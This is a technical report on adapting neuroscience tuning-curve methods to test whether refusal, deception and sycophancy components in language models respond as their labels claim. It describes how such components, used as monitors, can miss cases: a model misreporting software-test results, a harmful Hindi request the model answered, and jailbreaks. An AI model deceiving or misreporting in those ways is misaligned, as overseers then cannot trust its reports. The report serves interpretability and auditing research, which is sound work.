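# Tuning-curve methods for measuring the selectivity of safety-relevant components in language models

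## Tuning curves and the parts of a language model

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's average response as an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus in steps. Neurophysiologists use these curves to find out what brain cells respond to. Researchers can draw the same kind of graph for a large language model because they can record every number inside it.

A *component* is any part of a model whose activity a researcher can record as one number. AI safety researchers have identified components that seem connected with refusing a request, deceiving someone or telling users what they want to hear, and have named them after those behaviours, often on the basis of a handful of examples. A tuning curve checks whether the name fits by measuring the component's response to a graded series of inputs, including inputs that should not activate it.

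### Orientation tuning in the visual cortex

The textbook example of a tuning curve comes from neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex. Many V1 neurons fire when a line or a pattern of stripes at a certain angle falls on one small patch of the visual field, the neuron's receptive field. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, recorded hundreds of such neurons in two anaesthetised macaques. They showed the animals a small disc of stripes drifting in 36 directions, 10 degrees apart and in shuffled order. Each pattern appeared for one second at a time and was repeated 5 or 10 times. For each neuron, they calculated the mean firing rate, in spikes per second, while the stripes were visible. The neuron's tuning curve is this rate plotted against direction.

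The tuning curve peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation. Most of the neurons had two peaks, because stripes at one angle can drift in either of two directions. The width of a peak shows how far the stripes can turn before the response drops. To measure it, the team fitted a bell-shaped curve, found the angle on each side where the response had fallen to a set fraction of the peak, and took half the distance between the two angles. The usual fraction is 70.7%, or one over the square root of two. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, a modelling study, uses the same measure and the same fraction. The median width was about 16 to 17 degrees.

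A second number compares the peak with the response to stripes at right angles to it:

orientation index = (R_preferred − R_orthogonal) / (R_preferred + R_orthogonal)

The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to both and 1 for a neuron that is silent at right angles. The medians were close to 0.7, which means the response at right angles was a little under a fifth of the peak.

A tuning curve plots average responses, so it doesn't show how much responses vary from one repeat to the next. Neurons in layer 4C, the input layer of V1, had about the same orientation index as neurons in other layers and slightly wider peaks. Yet in most sessions Zhu and colleagues could tell two orientations apart better from layer 4C activity than from activity in the layers above or below, apparently because layer 4C neurons responded more consistently across repeats. The measure *d-prime* accounts for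 this variation by dividing the difference between two average responses by their common standard deviation. Averages of 10 and 4 give a d-prime of 2 if the standard deviation is 3, and 1 if it is 6.

In a language model, the scatter comes from differences between prompts. Brain cells are noisy, but a model's activity can be recorded completely and without noise, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, their roadmap of what neuroscience might offer AI safety. Running the same prompt ten times therefore teaches an experimenter almost nothing, so the repeats have to be ten different prompts that share the same value of the property being tested.

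### Selectivity and invariance

*Selectivity* is the degree to which a component responds only to a small, specific set of inputs. *Invariance*, which neurophysiologists also call *tolerance*, is the degree to which a response persists through changes to the input that preserve the relevant meaning. The two are easy to confuse, and early recordings from cats show why they should be distinguished.

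Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, moved a slit of light across the receptive fields of cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex. These cells responded about equally at every angle of the slit, so they were invariant to orientation and not selective for it. In the cortex, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly weaken or abolish the response of a "simple" cell, and moving the stimulus slightly could do the same. Simple cells are therefore selective for orientation but do not tolerate a change of position. "Complex" cells combine selectivity for orientation with tolerance to changes of position. One of them did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across.

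In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) reported that they had also found both kinds of cell in monkeys. Most of the monkey cells still responded best to the same stimulus shape when the colour of the light changed.

Simple and complex cells both have sharply peaked orientation tuning curves, so the experimenter has to vary position separately to distinguish them. Similarly, a component of a language model might respond strongly to English requests for bomb-making instructions, weakly to requests about fireworks and not at all to requests about baking. Its curve would show strong selectivity, but the component would lack invariance to language if it did not respond to the same bomb-making request in French. A component that responds to every request in every language is invariant to language but not selective.

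Selectivity also does not measure how often a component misses its concept. A component's *sensitivity* is the share of inputs containing its concept that it responds to. A component that responds only to deceptive text might still miss nine out of ten deceptive texts.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector at each token, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers read components from the residual stream, or from the layers that add to it, in three ways.

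A *neuron* is one hidden unit in an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. The activation is the number to record for a neuron's tuning curve.

A *direction* is a vector in activation space. Its activity at a token is the projection of the residual stream h onto it, which is the dot product h · v when the direction v has length one. No direction in the model is marked as special, so the researcher has to choose one. One common method is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Another is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier on activations, and use its weights as the direction.

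An *SAE feature* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active units. It approximates h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and most of the f values are zero. The number to record for feature i is fᵢ. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders with 64 times as many units as the activation vector had dimensions, and allowed 32 units to be active at a time. That sparsity makes one thing simpler for the experimenter. An SAE feature is often at exactly zero, so "it responded" has a ready meaning, whereas a projection is hardly ever exactly zero and needs a threshold.

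All three readings give one value per token, so an experimenter who wants one point per prompt must decide in advance whether to use the last token's value, the average or the maximum. This choice can change the shape of the curve.

### Detecting a property and driving a behaviour

*Refusal* is declining to do what the user asked. *Deception is* producing output that would lead someone to a false belief when the model has the correct information, as its other answers or its activations may show. *Sycophancy* is shifting answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. All three terms describe what a model does, not the topic of the text it processes. For example, a model that accurately summarises a novel about a con man is processing text about deception but is not deceiving anyone.

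Researchers can therefore label a component "refusal" for either of two reasons. It may detect something in the input, such as a dangerous request, or it may make output like "I can't help with that" more likely. Both kinds of component would be active on ordinary dangerous requests, and their tuning curves might look alike.

Intervention separates them by showing how behaviour changes when the experimenter removes a component's contribution (*ablation*) or adds to it (*steering*). *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs as tools for developing language models, describes a common steering method. The researcher compares SAE activations on positive and negative example sets, picks the feature that best separates the sets, and adds a multiple of its direction to the hidden state as the model generates text.

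The feature that best separates the examples may not be a good one for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction would promote if translated directly into output words. The input score is high when the feature is active on those tokens in the text, and the output score is high when strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to produce them. Features with high output scores steered far better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The experiments tested only residual-stream features, one at a time, but the same caution applies to any label based only on the inputs that activate a feature or other component.

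Ablation also has a weakness, because models contain redundant mechanisms. Mineault and colleagues describe how this redundancy makes it hard to remove an unwanted behaviour by ablating the units involved in it. If a behaviour survives the ablation of a component, that component may still have been driving it alongside others.

### Sparse and distributed coding

Neuroscientists have long asked whether one component can stand for one concept. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow answered with a "neuron doctrine" of five dogmas, which he called speculative. The doctrine holds that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. It also holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word names, and that a high firing rate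 means high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature is present.

In a language model, twice the activity in a component labelled "deception" does not necessarily mean twice the reason to worry, though that last dogma may tempt people monitoring the component to think so. Higher activity could equally reflect a more blatant lie, a longer passage about lying or a second concept that drives the same component.

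The caricature of Barlow's view is the grandmother cell, a single neuron that represents a single person. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin invented it as a joke for a lecture at MIT in 1969. Barwich contrasts it with *sparse coding*, in which a small group of neurons represents a concept and each neuron may also respond to other things. For example, the "Jennifer Aniston" cells found in human patients also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. In *distributed coding*, a concept is represented by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

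"Sparse" has two meanings that call for different measurements. *Lifetime sparseness* is how few of the stimuli activate a given component, and *population sparseness* is how few components respond to a given stimulus. If each of a thousand components responds to 1% of prompts, lifetime sparseness is high. But if they all respond to the same 1%, each of those prompts activates every component, and population sparseness for those prompts is zero.

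The leading explanation for why artificial networks mix concepts together is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving concepts overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at nearly right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

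Overlap between concept directions does, however, affect tuning curves. For example, two concepts might have directions with a dot product of 0.1. If the second concept is present with strength 20 and the first is absent, the projection onto the first direction is still 2. The experimenter then has to work out whether this value is a weak response to the first concept or leakage from the second.

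Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites them as one reason to think that its small networks resemble real ones, and describes neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers as often extremely polysemantic. Mineault and colleagues report that published estimates of the share of language-model neurons with a single meaning range from 0% to 35%, depending on the model and the criterion. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many SAE features are substantially more specific than individual neurons, although researchers still dispute how hard neurons are to interpret.

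Whether a model represents a concept with few or many components therefore depends on which kind of component one counts. For example, a model might represent refusal along a single direction to which thousands of neurons each add a little. Refusal would then be sparse in terms of directions but distributed across neurons.

### What a label leaves out

An auditor, someone who checks a model for dangerous behaviour, may want to use a "deception" component as an alarm. The label usually comes from the texts on which the component was most active. Those texts are weak evidence about the far more numerous texts on which it was moderately active, and they may share something other than deception. If the component tracks crime fiction, the alarm will go off for novels but not when a model misreports the results of a software test.

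Automatic labelling does not remove the problem. Usually, a language model writes a description of a feature from its top examples, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The description is scored on how accurate those predictions are. Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on trained transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The scores were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. The random networks had learned nothing about deception or any other concept, but their features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe correctly. A feature can therefore score highly just because it responds to a particular word.

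*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to go beyond top examples in an artificial network. It studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to respond to curved lines. Many of the images that most excited one of these neurons, 3b:379, were clocks, so someone who looked only at the top examples could have called it a clock detector.

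The team took images that excited each neuron and rotated them step by step. Every neuron had a bell-shaped curve around its own preferred angle, much like a V1 cell, and as one stopped firing the next one started. The team then drew artificial curves, varying orientation and curvature independently. Some of these plain drawings raised a neuron's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference, as one would hope. The team also tested sharp angles as a control, and the neurons responded less to angles that looked less like curves. One flaw was that barely visible changes to the drawings could shift the activity by several standard deviations.

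Cammarata also sorted by hand more than 800 images drawn from the whole range of 3b:379's activity, without seeing the activations. Nearly all the images that produced strong responses contained curves. Weak responses were far more common, and most of the images that produced them did not contain curves. When the team weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's total output, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%. This supports the label reasonably well, but the share is much lower than the top examples would suggest.

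The method also works on SAE features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the same artificial curves on features from the same classifier, and found features for orientations that the known neurons did not cover. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* showed striped gratings to sparse autoencoders and related networks trained on patches of photographs, and measured how selective their units were for orientation.

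Mineault and colleagues list tuning curves in a table of methods shared by neuroscience and interpretability research, next to "probing artificial neurons with parameterized inputs". Their only worked example is the curve detectors. They propose adapting more of neuroscience's methods to AI, but they single out methods that interpretability researchers have seldom tried, such as dynamical systems analysis. They do not set out a programme of tuning curves for refusal or deception.

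For safety components, the first and last steps of the procedure are well established. Researchers have found refusal directions by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, then ablated those directions or steered with them. They have also trained probes on honest and deceptive answers, and steered models along directions for sycophancy. A component chosen because it separates two sets of prompts will separate those two sets, so researchers usually test it on *held-out data*, meaning examples not used to choose or fit it.

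The curve detectors most clearly demonstrate the steps in between, which are grading the stimulus in small increments and separately varying everything that should not matter. Tuning curves for language-model components are hard to find under that name, but studies may have measured them without using the term. For example, a study that ranks requests by harmfulness and plots the activity of a refusal direction against the ranking has drawn a tuning curve.

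## Choosing components and test prompts

A language model with 7 billion parameters has several hundred thousand neurons, and any vector in its activation space is a possible direction, which is too many to test them all. Researchers therefore start by picking a few candidates that seem connected with refusal, deception or sycophancy. Each way of picking them favours components with particular properties, and those properties show up in the tuning curves.

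### Finding candidate components

The simplest way to get a direction is to take a difference in means at one layer and token position:

v = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts)

This vector contains every average difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are mostly short commands and the harmless ones mostly long questions, part of v reflects whether a prompt is a command, and the tuning curve will be too high for harmless commands.

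*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) instead subtracts averages taken over the model's responses. The prompts come in almost identical pairs, one harmful and one neutral. The model typically refuses the harmful prompt and answers the neutral one, so the difference between the averages reflects both the model's internal activity during refusal and the wording of refusals. A component found this way might therefore respond to any text that politely turns something down, such as an email declining an invitation.

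Once they have a refusal direction d, Chu and colleagues use it to score neurons. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, the push along d is

score = average of a × (w · d) over the tokens of the responses to harmful prompts

A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a w · d of 0.3 scores 0.6. It ranks above a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and a w · d of 1, which scores 0.5 despite being much more closely aligned with d. The score also doesn't compare refusals with harmless responses. A neuron that pushes by 0.6 on every response therefore scores the same as one that does so only during refusals, although the first neuron's tuning curve will be flat. Subtracting the same average for harmless responses would reduce the first neuron's score to zero.

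Another approach is to compare a model before and after safety training. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with three open models. They ran the same text through a version trained only to follow instructions and a version with further training for safety, then scored each neuron by the root-mean-square difference between its activations in the two versions. They kept the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model, or 3% to 6% of its neurons.

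A change score has no sign, so the neurons it selects may have become more or less active. It also does not show why they changed. The safety training in this study multiplied activations by learned factors, which probably favours neurons that were already very active. The top neurons for safety overlapped substantially with the top neurons for helpfulness. The method could also miss a neuron that detected harmful requests all along, if training only changed how later layers use its output.

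### Statistical certification

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, test every neuron separately. They recorded activations at the last token of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 200 exam questions from MMLU. (They count the two inputs of each gated neuron as two neurons.) They kept the neurons that were more active on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, and checked the difference with a t-test, using a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Then they calculated where the exam questions fell between the other two sets:

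ρ = (mean on exam questions − mean on ordinary instructions) / (mean on harmful requests − mean on ordinary instructions)

They dropped neurons with a ρ above 0.5, because these also respond to normal tasks. They ranked the rest by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary instruction does.

The t-test was a weak filter because almost every neuron's activation differed significantly between harmful and ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a fixed number of neurons from the top of the ranking, such as 1,000 or 2,500. Even a small difference can be significant. With 200 prompts in each set and equal spread, the t statistic is ten times d-prime, so a d-prime of 0.3 gives a t of 3 and a p-value of about 0.003. If the activations are roughly normal, the same d-prime gives an AUROC of only 0.58, where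 0.5 is chance.

The 5% limit also covers only neurons that respond no differently to harmful and ordinary prompts. The two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so a neuron that tracks the style of Alpaca's instructions could pass every test without having anything to do with harm. The filter on ρ also guarantees that the surviving neurons respond fairly weakly to exam questions. If exam questions appear in the tuning curve as harmless controls, the low response to them is a result of how the neurons were selected.

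### Choosing SAE features by their labels

Researchers often choose SAE features just by searching their automatic labels for words like "deception". In the standard labelling method, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, GPT-4 writes each label from only five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI scored the labels on either random excerpts or a mixture of random and top-activating ones. The mixture gives steadier scores but biases them towards strong activations.

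Such labels often fit only the strongest responses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that 79% of randomly chosen SAE features had a rule describing when they were active, but only 26% had one that passed a test on held-out data. For ordinary neurons, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the automatic explanations with the highest confidence.

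A label can also leave out what the component does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. For the safety experiments in *Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore combined descriptions with top passages and a readout of each neuron's output vector. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

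In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) filter features before labelling them. They assembled 10,000 pairs of queries about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. In each pair, one query contains a sensitive concept, and the other is a language model's rewrite that removes the concept while keeping the rest as similar as possible. A feature passes if its sensitivity (which the team calls recall) and its precision (the share of concept queries among all queries that activate it) are both high enough. A model then labels the remaining features from examples at several levels of activation, which is better than using only the top examples.

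This produced 1,758 labelled safety features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The labels are rough. When Weng and colleagues compared three labelling models, predictions based on the best model's labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations. A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

Such features can fail to respond to inputs they appear to cover. Three features that seemed to track adult websites barely responded to onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classified the site as adult. A feature labelled as sexual exploitation and human trafficking had an activation of 0.62 on an English request about exploiting a child and 0 on the Hindi version. The model refused the English request but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi one. Anyone who chose that feature by its label and tested it only in English would have missed this failure.

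### Separating selection from measurement

A component that is selected and measured on the same prompts can look selective by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 100,000 neurons that have no connection with harm, using 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts. By chance, the best of them will have a d-prime of about 1.5, but on new prompts its d-prime will be zero on average. The researcher should therefore choose components on one set of prompts and measure their tuning curves on another.

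A random split of one dataset removes this kind of luck, but both halves still have the same quirks. If every harmful prompt in the dataset is a command, a component that separates commands from questions will do so just as well in the second half. Choosing components on some topics and sources and measuring them on others is safer. Chen and colleagues found their neurons with one dataset and tested them on four others, where copying the neurons' activations from the safety-trained model still made the less safe models safer. This is good evidence that the neurons matter beyond the original dataset, though it doesn't establish what they respond to.

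### Building the prompts

A tuning curve needs a stimulus property that varies in steps. For requests about locks, five levels of harm might look like this:

1. Who invented the pin tumbler lock?
2. How does a pin tumbler lock work?
3. How do locksmiths open a door when the owner has lost the key?
4. How could someone open a lock without the owner noticing?
5. Help me break into my neighbour's house while she is away.

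People who haven't seen the activations should assign the prompts' harm levels. If the experimenter ranks the prompts by the tested model's refusals, the curve will show how the component relates to refusing, even if its axis is labelled "harm". Harm also has no natural unit, unlike orientation, which is measured in degrees. The step from level 2 to level 3 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, so the order of the points is more informative than the exact slope between them.

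The lock prompts differ in many words as well as in harm. *Minimal pairs* keep the wording nearly constant. Chu and colleagues, for example, compare a request to explain how to make a bomb from everyday items with the same request in which "model" replaces "bomb". They use these pairs to find attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head scores highly if its attention from the last token of the prompt to the changed word is stronger when that word is harmful.

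Minimal pairs have a weakness of their own, because a component that responds to the word "bomb" in any context would also pass. *Near-miss distractors* deal with this. They are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a recipe for bath bombs. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) lists tests with distractors among the existing methods for scoring feature descriptions. A good set also includes harmful requests without any alarming words:

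| | Contains "kill" | Does not contain "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I stop a Python process? |
| Harmful | How do I kill my neighbour? | How do I make sure my neighbour never wakes up? |

A component that tracks harm should respond to the bottom row, and one that tracks the word should respond to the left column. With only the top right and bottom left prompts, the experimenter couldn't tell the two components apart.

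Prompts written for an experiment tend to be cleaner than what users type. Natural text shows what activates the component in practice, provided the experimenter samples from the component's whole range of activity, as Cammarata did with the curve detector. But dangerous requests are rare in most natural text, so a sample of ordinary size may include very few.

At the other extreme, the experimenter can optimise prompts to drive the component as strongly as possible. This may reveal a stimulus that nobody thought of, but it may also produce strange text that no user would write. A strong response to such text is weak evidence of how the component behaves on real requests.

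### A design with 1,600 prompts

Five levels of harm, eight topics, four formats and ten paraphrases give 5 × 8 × 4 × 10 = 1,600 prompts. The formats might be a question, a command, a scene in a story and a comment in code. Every level appears with every topic in every format.

| Factor | What it lets the experimenter conclude | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 levels of harm | Whether the response rises steadily, jumps at a threshold or peaks in the middle | A gradual rise and a sudden jump look the same |
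| 8 topics | Whether the response follows harm in general or only one subject, such as weapons | Harm and subject matter vary together |
| 4 formats | Whether the response depends on how the request is presented | A preference for commands can look like a preference for harm |
| 10 paraphrases | How much the response varies between wordings of the same request | One odd wording can look like an effect of level, topic or format |

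A model may use different refusal directions for different categories of harm, so averaging over all eight topics could produce a smooth curve that describes none of them. The experimenter should plot the eight curves separately before combining them.

Each point on the combined curve is an average of 320 prompts, but it is less precise than an average of 320 independent prompts would be, because the prompts cover only eight topics. If the average response varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2, adding paraphrases cannot reduce the standard error below about 2/√8 = 0.7. To estimate how well the curve would hold for new topics, the experimenter should resample whole topics rather than individual prompts. Adding topics is usually a better use of effort than adding paraphrases.

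The design does not by itself separate components that detect harm from those that drive refusal. The most useful prompts for telling them apart are at middle levels of harm, where the model refuses some requests and answers others at the same level. The experimenter should record which requests the model refuses and compare the component's activity between the two groups. The experimenter should also check prompt length, because the more harmful requests may be longer.

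### The interpretability illusion

Even a careful experimenter can reach the wrong conclusion if all the text comes from one source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model. The paper's "neurons" are single coordinates of the vector in BERT's final layer, so they are directions in this report's terms.

The sentences that most activated coordinate 221 had a different theme in each dataset. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and often began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out or handling objects. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear but different label for the coordinate.

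The team then collected the top ten sentences for 25 coordinates and 33 random directions from four datasets. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each group had something in common, without knowing whether they were top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of groups of random sentences. Coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. A convincing pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special, since random directions produce patterns about as often as coordinates do.

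Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The datasets occupied different regions of that space, so the sentences farthest along a direction came from a different region in each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten can share a topic because they are neighbours, even if the topic has no general connection with the direction.

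The team also measured something close to a tuning curve. They sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether each common word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, so most trends found in one dataset did not hold in all of them.

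Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets to reduce the risk of this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples for each neuron from at least two parts of The Pile, a varied collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text, because the top examples might then all come from the same part. For a safety component, the experimenter can avoid this by taking examples from each source separately, even where the activations are lower.

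### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

The choice of text also matters for the strongest recent evidence that neurons have simple descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. The team then tested what another model, the judge, could do with the descriptions.

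Given a description of the neuron, the judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would respond to a passage, when the non-activating passages were random text. This test is easy because most random text is unrelated to the description. For example, a neuron might respond only to instructions for making explosives but be described as just "chemistry". If the test contains 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 random ones, one of which happens to be about chemistry, a judge who follows the description gets 199 out of 200 right. Replacing the random passages with 100 ordinary chemistry texts lowers the judge's score to 100 out of 200, which is no better than guessing.

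The judge's second task was to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. This is harder because the judge has to predict both where and how strongly the neuron responds. The simulation recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also considers detecting whole passages easier than simulation, but it warns that scoring simulations by correlation, the usual method, can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Goodfire's measure is better in this respect because it depends on the effect on the model's output. It applies to strong activations, which Goodfire found have most of the influence on that output, but a safety component's weak response to a disguised request could still matter to an auditor.

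Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, but it does not rule out other things that also drive them. For example, a neuron that responds to both explosives and fireworks could exceed its corpus maximum on a text about explosives, and this test would not reveal its response to fireworks.

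In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested harder ones, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Jailbreaks are the most important of these for safety components, because they are harmful requests written so that the model won't treat them as harmful.

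### A closed loop in the monkey visual system

Neuroscientists have automated a similar cycle of describing and testing. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. They used a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings from the monkeys to predict how each neuron would respond to an image.

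For each neuron, the team ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and picked the 15 with the strongest predicted responses. A language model turned captions of these photographs into a short description of what the neuron prefers. The team then used an image generator to make new pictures from the description, adjusted their position, size and angle to suit the neuron, and used the twin to predict the responses. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, they did the same with the 15 photographs with the weakest predicted responses.

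For 96.1% of neurons in both V4 and V1, the best new image drew a response above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to photographs. When the team adjusted random images in the same way, only 8.8% of V4 neurons passed that mark. This control separates the effect of the description from that of the search over positions and angles. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked well in V4 but less well in V1, where the new images pushed only 56.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile, against 23.5% for random images. Lad and colleagues suggest that some V1 preferences are too fine-grained to put into words.

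No monkey saw the new images, so the test depends on the twin being accurate for images unlike its training data. The test also counts only the best image for each neuron. One V4 neuron preferred eye-like shapes on any background colour, but the generated images did not fully reproduce that tolerance. An image can therefore pass even if the description is wrong about the neuron's invariance.

An experimenter with a language model can run the same loop without a twin, because the model itself can be tested directly. For a component labelled "refusal", one language model would describe what seems to activate it, and another would use the description to write new prompts. If the description is right, half of these prompts should activate the component, and the other half should be near misses that do not. As a control, the experimenter can write prompts from the description of an unrelated component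 and optimise them equally hard. If the near misses also activate the component, the description is too broad, and the next round should start from those prompts.

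## Measuring how narrowly a component responds

A tuning curve needs one response value per prompt, but the average over tokens, the maximum and the last token's value can each mislead in a different way.

### Choosing a token

Averaging a component's activation over all the tokens in a prompt dilutes a brief response. If the activation is 10 on the word "bomb" and 0 everywhere else, the average is 1 in a prompt of 10 tokens and 0.1 in a prompt of 100. Taking the maximum instead tends to give higher values for longer prompts, because they have more chances to produce a high activation. For pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is about 1.5 over 10 tokens and 2.5 over 100. If the more harmful prompts are also longer, averaging can hide a real rise in the curve, and taking the maximum can make the curve rise even when the component doesn't respond to harmfulness.

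Reading one fixed token avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues read the last token of each request, after the model has processed the rest. A component that responds only to the word "bomb" may have returned to zero by then, so the curve for the maximum is also worth plotting, using prompts of equal length. If the curve is clear for the maximum but flat for the last token, the component may be responding to individual words rather than to the request as a whole.

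### Positive and negative activations

Many current models have gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A gated neuron computes two numbers from the incoming vector, a gate g and an input u, and combines them:

activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish(g) is close to g when g is large and positive. When g is negative, Swish(g) is also negative but never falls below about −0.28. The activation is therefore positive when g and u are either both positive or both negative.

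These combinations can occur in quite different text. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". In 68% of cases g was positive and u negative, which makes the activation negative, and the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17% of cases both were negative, and the strongest of these activations often came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". When both were positive, the activation was also positive, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the text.

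Recording only positive activations can miss a neuron's main role. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has its gate open only when its activation is negative. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron with positive activations on text about negation and minus signs, and larger negative activations on phrases about time, such as "it wasn't until 1817". *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) provides causal evidence that the negative side matters. Blocking only the negative inputs to the activation functions of a small group of neurons damaged the model's grammar far more than doing the same to control neurons.

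The simplest remedy is to treat the two signs as two components:

r⁺ = max(r, 0) and r⁻ = max(−r, 0)

When each sign is treated as a separate component, an activation of −4 counts as 0 for the positive component and 4 for the negative one. Cammarata also counts each sign separately in estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, as inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For gated neurons, the experimenter should also record the sign of g, because the positive side alone mixes two patterns in Gerstner and Schütze's example.

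Some neurophysiologists use absolute values instead, as in *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity*, a study of mouse visual cortex. This is risky for a language model because a component with an activation of +5 on bomb requests and −5 on bread recipes would appear to respond equally to both.

### The shape of the curve

The next step is to average the responses at each level of the stimulus and see what shape the averages make. The table shows four possible curves over five levels of harm. R² is the share of the variation between the averages that a fitted line or curve accounts for.

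| Shape | Average response at levels 1 to 5 | R² of a straight line | Extra R² from a quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Step | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Rise that levels off | 0, 6, 9, 10, 10 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Peak | 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

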